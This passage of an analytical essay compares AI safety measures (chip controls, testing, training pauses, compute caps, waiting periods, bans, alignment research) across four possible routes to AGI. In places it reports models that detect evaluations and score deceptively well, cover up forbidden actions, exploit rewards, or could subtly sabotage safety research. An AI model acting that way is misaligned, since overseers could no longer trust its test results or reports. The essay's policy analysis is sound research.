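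Jack Lindsey, who works on the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, gave a broader judgement in December in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He was summarising experience, not reporting an experiment, but his judgement covers newer models and real incidents, including attacks on real computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. It also fits part of what Kutasov and colleagues found. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like the tests and had a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training.

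Neel Nanda writes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's misalignment tests, apparently because it had become much better at recognising tests. Gibbs reports that Christiano gave the same warning in Toronto, saying that models already adjust their behaviour to what an evaluator appears to want. A low score can therefore mean that a model has good values, that it was trained on similar questions, or that it detected that it was being tested.

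### What today's models can tell us about AGI

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Hubinger calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". He would even find it hard to choose between trusting the values that Claude 3 Opus would reach after ideal reflection and trusting those of an average person. But he doesn't think good behaviour now shows much about future systems, and he remains very worried about them. Byrnes goes further and says that the behaviour of language models is no evidence either way about the kind of superintelligence he expects.

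If scaling leads to AGI, Byrnes's claim is too strong, because the future system would learn from human text and then from rewards, as current ones do. But the balance between the two is changing, and a model that learned mostly from text is a poor guide to one that learned mostly from rewards, so trends would be more informative than any single result. Patel reports that Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, but that Christiano gives no current approach better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

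Byrnes says it hardly matters whether superintelligence comes from language models or from something new, since he expects ruthlessness in both cases. Researchers could test this for language models by increasing outcome-based training in steps and measuring whether the model's honesty and restraint decline in situations it doesn't recognise as tests. A steady decline would support Byrnes. If restraint held up while the model kept moving beyond human knowledge, the commenter's more hopeful view would look more plausible.

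No such test is possible yet for an algorithm that hasn't been discovered. If AGI learns from scratch with a reward function, Claude's good behavior isn't evidence about the new system's goals, because Claude learned that behavior by imitating text, which the new system might never do. Older game-playing agents would be a closer comparison, and they often exploited badly chosen rewards, which isn't encouraging. But they were narrow systems without anything like human social instincts, so their behavior doesn't show whether a better reward function would work.

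On the self-improvement route, current models are direct evidence about the first step, since they already write training data and grade their successors. That evidence becomes less relevant with each generation. If a later model discovers a new learning algorithm, most of what researchers have learned about the goals of language models could stop applying.

Under the scaffolding route, the shipping industry would still cut its safety checks even if all ten companies bought AIs that pass every test in *Teaching Claude Why*.

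## Which safety measures depend on which route

Every safety plan depends on some account of how general intelligence will arrive, but few authors write theirs down. One exception is Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on AGI safety, by Shah and colleagues, which lists five assumptions and explains what each contributes to the plan.

### DeepMind's five assumptions

Most of the plan depends on the assumption that developers will keep building the leading AI systems within the current paradigm. Shah and colleagues define this paradigm broadly as learning and search with growing compute and data, helped by more efficient algorithms, and they include tools and scaffolds. They therefore expect future systems to learn from a signal that marks actions as good or bad. Much of the plan involves improving that signal, training on situations where a model fails, and having monitors that need little compute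 pass suspicious cases to more capable ones.

The other four assumptions are:

- AI won't stop improving at the human level. People can't reliably judge work that is beyond them, so AI has to help. For example, two copies of a model could point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge.
- Nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive, but 2030 is plausible. The plan therefore favours measures that developers can quickly add to the way they already train models.
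- Progress may accelerate once AI automates research, which would leave people little time to react. AI may then have to do some of the safety research.
- Capability won't jump far while compute and research effort rise gradually. Developers can therefore test their methods on each generation and leave much more capable systems for later.

Shah and colleagues consider two ways the current paradigm might not continue. If it stalls before AI can do severe harm, much of their research will matter less, but they say the plan will fail "relatively gracefully" because the danger will also be lower. If a new paradigm replaces it, many of their plans will no longer fit and they will have to fundamentally reconsider their approach.

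They think replacement is unlikely, partly because companies have less reason to invest in alternatives while current methods keep improving. But that would no longer hold if progress stalled. The graceful failure might then last only until companies moved their money to something new, and the plan would face the second problem soon after the first.

The defences against misuse also depend on the danger coming from a frontier model that one company controls, because they work by blocking access to that model. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the danger might come instead from several components working together, each of them easy to reproduce. Safeguards on one component wouldn't help, because an attacker could rebuild it without them. This part of the plan therefore fails on the scaffolding route, even though scaffolds belong to the paradigm that the plan assumes.

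### Compute thresholds and chip controls

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Chinese developers had been renting chips abroad that they couldn't import. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that one of these developers, Moonshot, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. The report relied on unnamed sources, but the forecast is what we would expect if capability depends heavily on compute.

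Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute than the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined.

Chinese models are closer to the frontier than these figures suggest. Training compute has grown about fourfold a year, so if only compute mattered, a ninefold gap would put China about 19 months behind. Dario Amodei of Anthropic says US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. The comparison is rough because national totals don't show how much compute goes into any one model. Still, something other than chips is probably helping China keep up.

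Chinese companies may have narrowed the gap with US ones through distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), quotes a US official who considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. If the official is right, limits on training in the United States would also slow China. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *How to pace the US frontier* and add that Chinese companies would have worse algorithms to steal.

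Open-weight models, which anyone can download, limit how long controls of this kind can work. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published its weights 12 days later. By 3 December it led the open-weight models on one independent index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). A licensing rule can delay such a model, but nobody can recall the weights once they are published.

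Thresholds based on training compute also go out of date. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given ability about 3.5-fold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 2.3 × 10^24 in three years. To keep covering models of that ability, a regulator would have to lower the threshold 43-fold and would end up supervising many more developers.

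The same paper supports the basic case for chip controls if scaling is the route to general intelligence. In its theoretical model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete. This relationship would no longer hold if AI could keep improving software on a fixed number of chips. On the self-improvement route, chip controls therefore work only to the extent that AI research needs large experiments.

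Controls on computing hardware help least if general intelligence depends on an algorithm that nobody has found yet. Byrnes, who expects tens of thousands of possible builders, writes in *Foom & Doom 1* that monitoring the giant data centres would help only marginally. If Greenblatt is right that the first versions will be inefficient, the first builders would need a large cluster, which would give regulators somewhat longer to act. If general intelligence comes from scaffolding instead, the November rule could restrict rented chips, but it wouldn't stop someone from running a downloaded model on hardware they already own.

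### Testing before release

Testing a model before release works if the model already has the dangerous ability, testers can bring it out, and the model can't do serious harm before release.

The scaling route comes closest to meeting these conditions. If a model tries to do something harmful in a test and can't, its developer can argue that no further safeguards are needed. Shah and colleagues warn that this argument may soon stop working for misalignment. Developers then have to test the safeguards too, and they give the testers advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences, because a real attacker might put in far more effort.

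A system that keeps learning after release could pass a test and later change. Shah and colleagues left this problem for future work, judging that models were far too weak at learning during use for their goals to change in this way, and that the necessary ability might not arrive without significant changes in architecture. A missing algorithm could be such a change. Testing would still catch some problems, but it would have to continue throughout the system's life.

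If AI is improving AI, a risk assessment at release comes too late, because a company can use a new model for research months before any customer sees it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) therefore proposes that the law require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, describes how a minimum testing period might work. The developer would send an auditor a short digital fingerprint of the model's exact weights. For a fixed number of days, starting at ten and perhaps rising to 90, it could use that version only for safety testing. An auditor could approve earlier use in an emergency, for example to counter a harmful model that was already causing damage. The fingerprint would prevent a company from testing one model and using another.

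If general intelligence comes from scaffolding, testers need to include the tools that customers will add, and to repeat the tests when those tools change. When a system is assembled from several companies' parts, there may be no single developer who can do this.

### Slowing the largest training runs

In November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He called the delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

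The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how long the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the postponement. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company can start the later run with better methods.

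This estimate depends on the route. If capability came only from the largest training runs, starting one six weeks late would delay progress by about six weeks. An estimate of two or three days makes sense only if most progress comes from research and research can largely make up for a late start. Even if the late start barely slows progress, Anthropic might use those six weeks to make its weights harder to steal.

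annawang warns that delaying training can create an algorithmic overhang, a stock of better methods that developers apply all at once when training resumes. The next model would then be a bigger step than usual, which would weaken the continuity that DeepMind's plan relies on.

#### A limit on pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another way to slow training. Companies would agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and wouldn't cross each limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI. The proposal uses pretraining loss, the best-measured quantity on the scaling route, to gauge how fast AI is advancing.

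Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Ifeng Tech's *OpenAI proposes a "speed limit sign" for AI* (2026) reports Kaplan's example of GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A limit based on loss would therefore have stopped the less capable model first.

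Kaplan also argued that companies could deliberately make their loss look worse with almost no downside. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter "Z". Such a model would predict ordinary text badly without being much less useful. They still think a limit would be better than nothing, though worse than other ways of slowing down.

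The most serious objection to a limit on pretraining is that it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries more risk of misalignment. Ifeng Tech reports that Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. A company that responded to the limit with more reinforcement learning could end up with models that are just as capable but less trustworthy. Pachocki's "other measurements" might prevent this if they covered what happens after pretraining.

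Neither kind of slowdown would do much on the scaffolding route, since developers could keep improving the software around existing models. Neither would stop a small group from looking for a different algorithm.

### Limits on research and self-improvement

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of compute that a company spends on making AI more capable. The paper roughly estimates that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. The cap would cover training as well as experiments, so it would also slow progress on the scaling route.

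To enforce it, each company would log every job on its chips and convert the hours into a common unit. AI and human reviewers would then sort the jobs, and an independent auditor would check the published totals. Work that improved both safety and capability would count as capability work, because a company could otherwise relabel much of its research as safety work. Larsen and Dean admit that many cases would be hard to classify.

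Auditors would also need these records to enforce rules that don't mention compute. A company legally barred from using its newest model for research could still do so on chips that nobody was monitoring. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) therefore considers verified reports necessary for nearly every limit on AI research short of switching the chips off.

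#### Waiting periods

Amodei proposes a law under which companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Both are aimed directly at the feedback loop, and two analyses estimate how much they would slow it:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
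|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

The second column of estimates comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement with Lifland isn't independent confirmation. The delays are modest because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

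Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who needs to stop, rather than slow down a little. He optimistically supposes that a runaway process would need six more generations of Claude. A 14-day wait for each would add at most 84 days, and by Gould and Bostock's estimate the real delay would be less than half that.

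elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, consider caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. A cap slows progress immediately, while a waiting period has more effect later, when AI does most of the research. They would combine the two if politics allowed it.

#### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress that AI has "dramatically accelerated". According to Cotra, the company meets it if it observes or expects capability to advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and if automation, rather than extra compute or some other input, is plausibly the cause. Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in its amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what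 it expected from future models and its overall pace of progress.

The condition about causes could make the threshold miss a danger. If progress doubled because a company bought many more chips for experiments, the threshold might not apply, although everyone would have just as little time to react. Tadepalli attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration to such chips and argues that this favours restrictions on R&D compute. A threshold based only on the pace of progress would apply whatever the cause.

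#### Side effects on other routes

Caps and waiting periods suit the self-improvement route, but a cap could backfire on the scaffolding route. In Larsen and Dean's example, the share of compute for capability research falls from 64% to 19%, while the share for customers rises from 19% to 51%. Many of those customers build agents. If general intelligence comes from connecting large numbers of agents, the cap would move compute from the laboratory to the customers, where general intelligence is likely to emerge.

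A cap on the leading companies would hardly affect someone testing a new algorithm on a few chips. But it could still slow the discovery of such an algorithm if AI agents inside those companies were the most likely to find it.

### Bans

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. It hasn't become law, and in November Casar made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority. *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason magazine, 2026) argues that the bill is far too broad.

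A law that bans superintelligence by what it can do covers all four routes, though it would be harder to enforce for some than for others. Inspectors can find a data centre full of new chips, but they would struggle to find a team of 15 with a new algorithm, and a dangerous network of agents might have no owner to prosecute. A law worded to cover dangerous systems before anyone can be sure they are dangerous will also cover some that are not dangerous.

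A ban on AI self-improvement needs a definition that separates self-improvement from ordinary programming. Amodei describes a spectrum from using AI to make a chip's calculations more efficient, which companies have done for years, to having AI build its successor with no human involvement. He wants a principled way to draw a line between these extremes and suggests the waiting period as a promising one.

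Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first and believes companies can build it safely. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China. If China refused, he would resume research only as fast as the United States needed to keep its lead. They disagree mainly about how hard alignment is, since Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. Their argument is about a race between large developers, but Byrnes thinks the people most likely to build superintelligence are outside that race and would not be covered by the pause.

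### Whether opposing language models favours riskier research

Byrnes wants AGI to come later, but he doubts that current campaigns will delay it and fears that some could help the wrong people. He thinks progress towards AGI depends on researchers who experiment with small models and publish their ideas and code openly. Public opposition to AI is mostly directed at language models, so a researcher trying to replace them can agree with the protesters and present the replacement as safer.

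He says almost everyone he can think of who does this research already describes it in words associated with safety, such as "controllability", "robustness" and "interpretability". He considers them sincere but mistaken, and expects regulators to believe them. He also thinks it would be nearly impossible to regulate people who experiment with small models and share the results.

One reply is that Byrnes's conclusion depends on his confidence that language models won't become superintelligent. Suppose a campaign delays language models by 12 months but brings a new algorithm forward by six, and p is the probability that AGI comes from language models. The average effect on AGI's arrival is

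12p − 6(1 − p) months

This is a delay whenever p is above one-third. Someone who thinks language models are 70% likely to lead to AGI would expect the campaign to delay AGI by 6.6 months, while Byrnes, with p near zero, would expect it to bring AGI forward by almost six. The numbers are invented, and the average doesn't account for differences in danger between the routes. If the new algorithm would be much harder to align, as Byrnes believes, p would have to be higher to justify the campaign.

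Campaigners could also oppose dangerous abilities instead of language models. The Sanders and Casar bill does this by naming superintelligence, so a researcher couldn't avoid the bill just by using a different algorithm. Byrnes supports educating the public about extinction risk without focusing on language models, although he expects this to delay AGI only slightly.

Another reply is that slowing progress on language models might also slow the search for their replacement, because AI increasingly helps with research. Byrnes thinks this help matters little, but that view is harder to defend if METR is right that AI caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration. Nobody has measured whether opposition to language models moves money or talent towards alternatives, so the effect he warns about is plausible, but there is little evidence of how large it is.

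### Alignment research

#### Experiments on current models

Alignment research on today's models is most useful if AGI closely resembles them. Even then, good behavior learned in training doesn't always carry over to new situations, so reaching AGI through scaling alone wouldn't guarantee that the results still hold.

If an undiscovered algorithm replaces language models, DeepMind's second line of defence should still mostly apply, because little of it depends on how the AI learns. It treats the AI as an untrusted employee, with limited access, records of what it does, and an isolated place to work. Techniques that read a chain of thought would be useless on a system that doesn't write one, and tools for examining neural networks might need rebuilding. Byrnes expects the new algorithm to make alignment much harder as well as different.

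On the scaffolding route, research on single models improves the parts of a system but doesn't show how they will behave together. On the self-improvement route, this research matters most at the start, because the first AI systems to do AI research will help shape all later systems.

#### Research done by AI

Shah and colleagues see AI as a way to speed up alignment research, whereas they say OpenAI has focused on automating it. They expect AI to accelerate safety and capability research at similar rates in the near future, because the two share many tasks, including writing experiments and preparing data. They don't know which will benefit more in the longer term.

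Safety work can fall behind even if AI speeds up safety research as much as it speeds up the research that leads to dangerous systems. Suppose a dangerous system is 42 months away, and making it safe takes 36 months of research plus six months of checking by people, so both would finish together. If AI makes all research ten times faster but the checking still takes six months, the dangerous system arrives in 4.2 months and the safety work finishes in 9.6, more than five months too late.

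In the longer term, DeepMind hopes to use bootstrapping, in which an aligned AI aligns its successor better than people could. Shah and colleagues note that only a model that is really aligned can do this. Monitoring and access controls may prevent a misaligned model from causing severe harm, but they can't make it try its best, and its overseers might not recognise subtle sabotage in original research. On the self-improvement route, AI help is therefore most necessary at the point where it is also most dangerous.

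Slower progress would leave more time for safety research, and some proposals would also give it more chips. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to examine whether to take those chips from the ones used to serve customers or from capability research. In the model's main case, taking them from customers early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. The best rule Gan tested also takes chips from capability research, but it lowers the probability by at most one more percentage point.

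These results assume that safety research produces knowledge that reduces the danger from later systems. If a missing algorithm makes most of that knowledge irrelevant, extra chips will reduce that danger much less. AI researchers could instead prepare for several possible algorithms, but they couldn't test their work on a system that doesn't exist.

### Theory that assumes no architecture

Agent foundations is the study of principles that would apply to any capable agent, however it was built. One example is the question of when an agent would let people switch it off. An answer that didn't depend on neural networks would be as useful for a brain-like AGI as for a language model, and might also apply to a group of agents that acts like one agent.

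Shah and colleagues recommend agent foundations, the science of deep learning, and formal methods as long-term research that could provide greater safety. They leave this research out of their main plan because powerful AI might arrive before it produces results. Experiments on current models produce results quickly, but those results may not apply to AGI.

A theory that fits every agent may be too general to explain much about any particular one. The theory of the perfect utility maximiser, for example, was a poor guide to how language models behave. To be useful, a general theory must be developed in time, and engineers must be able to apply it to their system. These conditions apply on every route, but the reason to attempt such a theory is strongest if general intelligence requires an algorithm that nobody has discovered yet, because little else can prepare us for one.

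### Secrecy about algorithms

AI companies already keep some of their methods secret, as Anthropic's redactions from METR's report show. Secrecy is most valuable if general intelligence depends on one simple idea that works on cheap hardware. But the discoverer would have to recognise the idea's importance before publishing it, and Byrnes expects the early versions to look unimpressive. If a secrecy rule applied only once a method was obviously powerful, the paper might already be online. Other researchers could also find the idea independently.

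If general intelligence comes from scaling, secrecy slows competitors but doesn't stop them from catching up. If the most valuable changes help mainly in very large training runs, as Epoch AI thinks is possible, a rival that learned about them would still need the chips for such runs. A scaffold is easier to copy, and many useful ones are already public.

If AI is improving AI, secrecy denies rivals the methods they need to start their own intelligence explosion, but it also makes it easier for one company to start one without outsiders knowing. Companies could reduce this problem by giving auditors and governments confidential access, as Anthropic did with METR, while keeping the technical details from competitors.

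### The measures compared

The table treats each route separately, although AGI could come from a combination of them. "Could backfire" means at least one of the harmful side effects described above is plausible on that route, not that the measure would do more harm than good overall.

| Measure | Scaling | Missing algorithm | Self-improvement | Scaffolding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds and chip controls | Help until costs fall | Little effect | Help if experiments need many chips | Help a little | Depends on the route |
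| Testing before release | Helps | Helps a little, if it continues after release | Helps if it precedes internal use | Helps if it includes the tools | Some help on all four |
| Slowing the largest training runs | Helps, but could backfire by favouring reinforcement learning | Could backfire by favouring alternatives | Little effect if research continues | Little effect | Could backfire |
| Limits on R&D compute | Help | Little effect | Help most | Could backfire by giving agents more chips | Could backfire |
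| Waiting periods before using new models for research | Help a little | Little effect | Help | Little effect | Depends on the route |
| Bans on superintelligence | Help if enforced | Very hard to enforce; campaigns against language models could backfire | Help if inspectors can see the research | Hard to apply to a network | Could backfire |
| Alignment research on current models | Helps | Much of it may not apply | Helps with the first generations | Helps with the parts | Depends on the route |
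| Alignment research done by AI | Helps if people can check it | Helps if it finishes before the discovery | Could backfire if the AI is misaligned | Helps if it studies whole systems | Could backfire |
| Theory that assumes no architecture | Helps if ready in time | Helps if ready in time | Helps if ready in time | Helps if it covers groups of agents | Some help on all four |
| Secrecy about algorithms | Slows followers | Helps if it starts early enough | Could backfire by hiding the process | Little effect | Could backfire |
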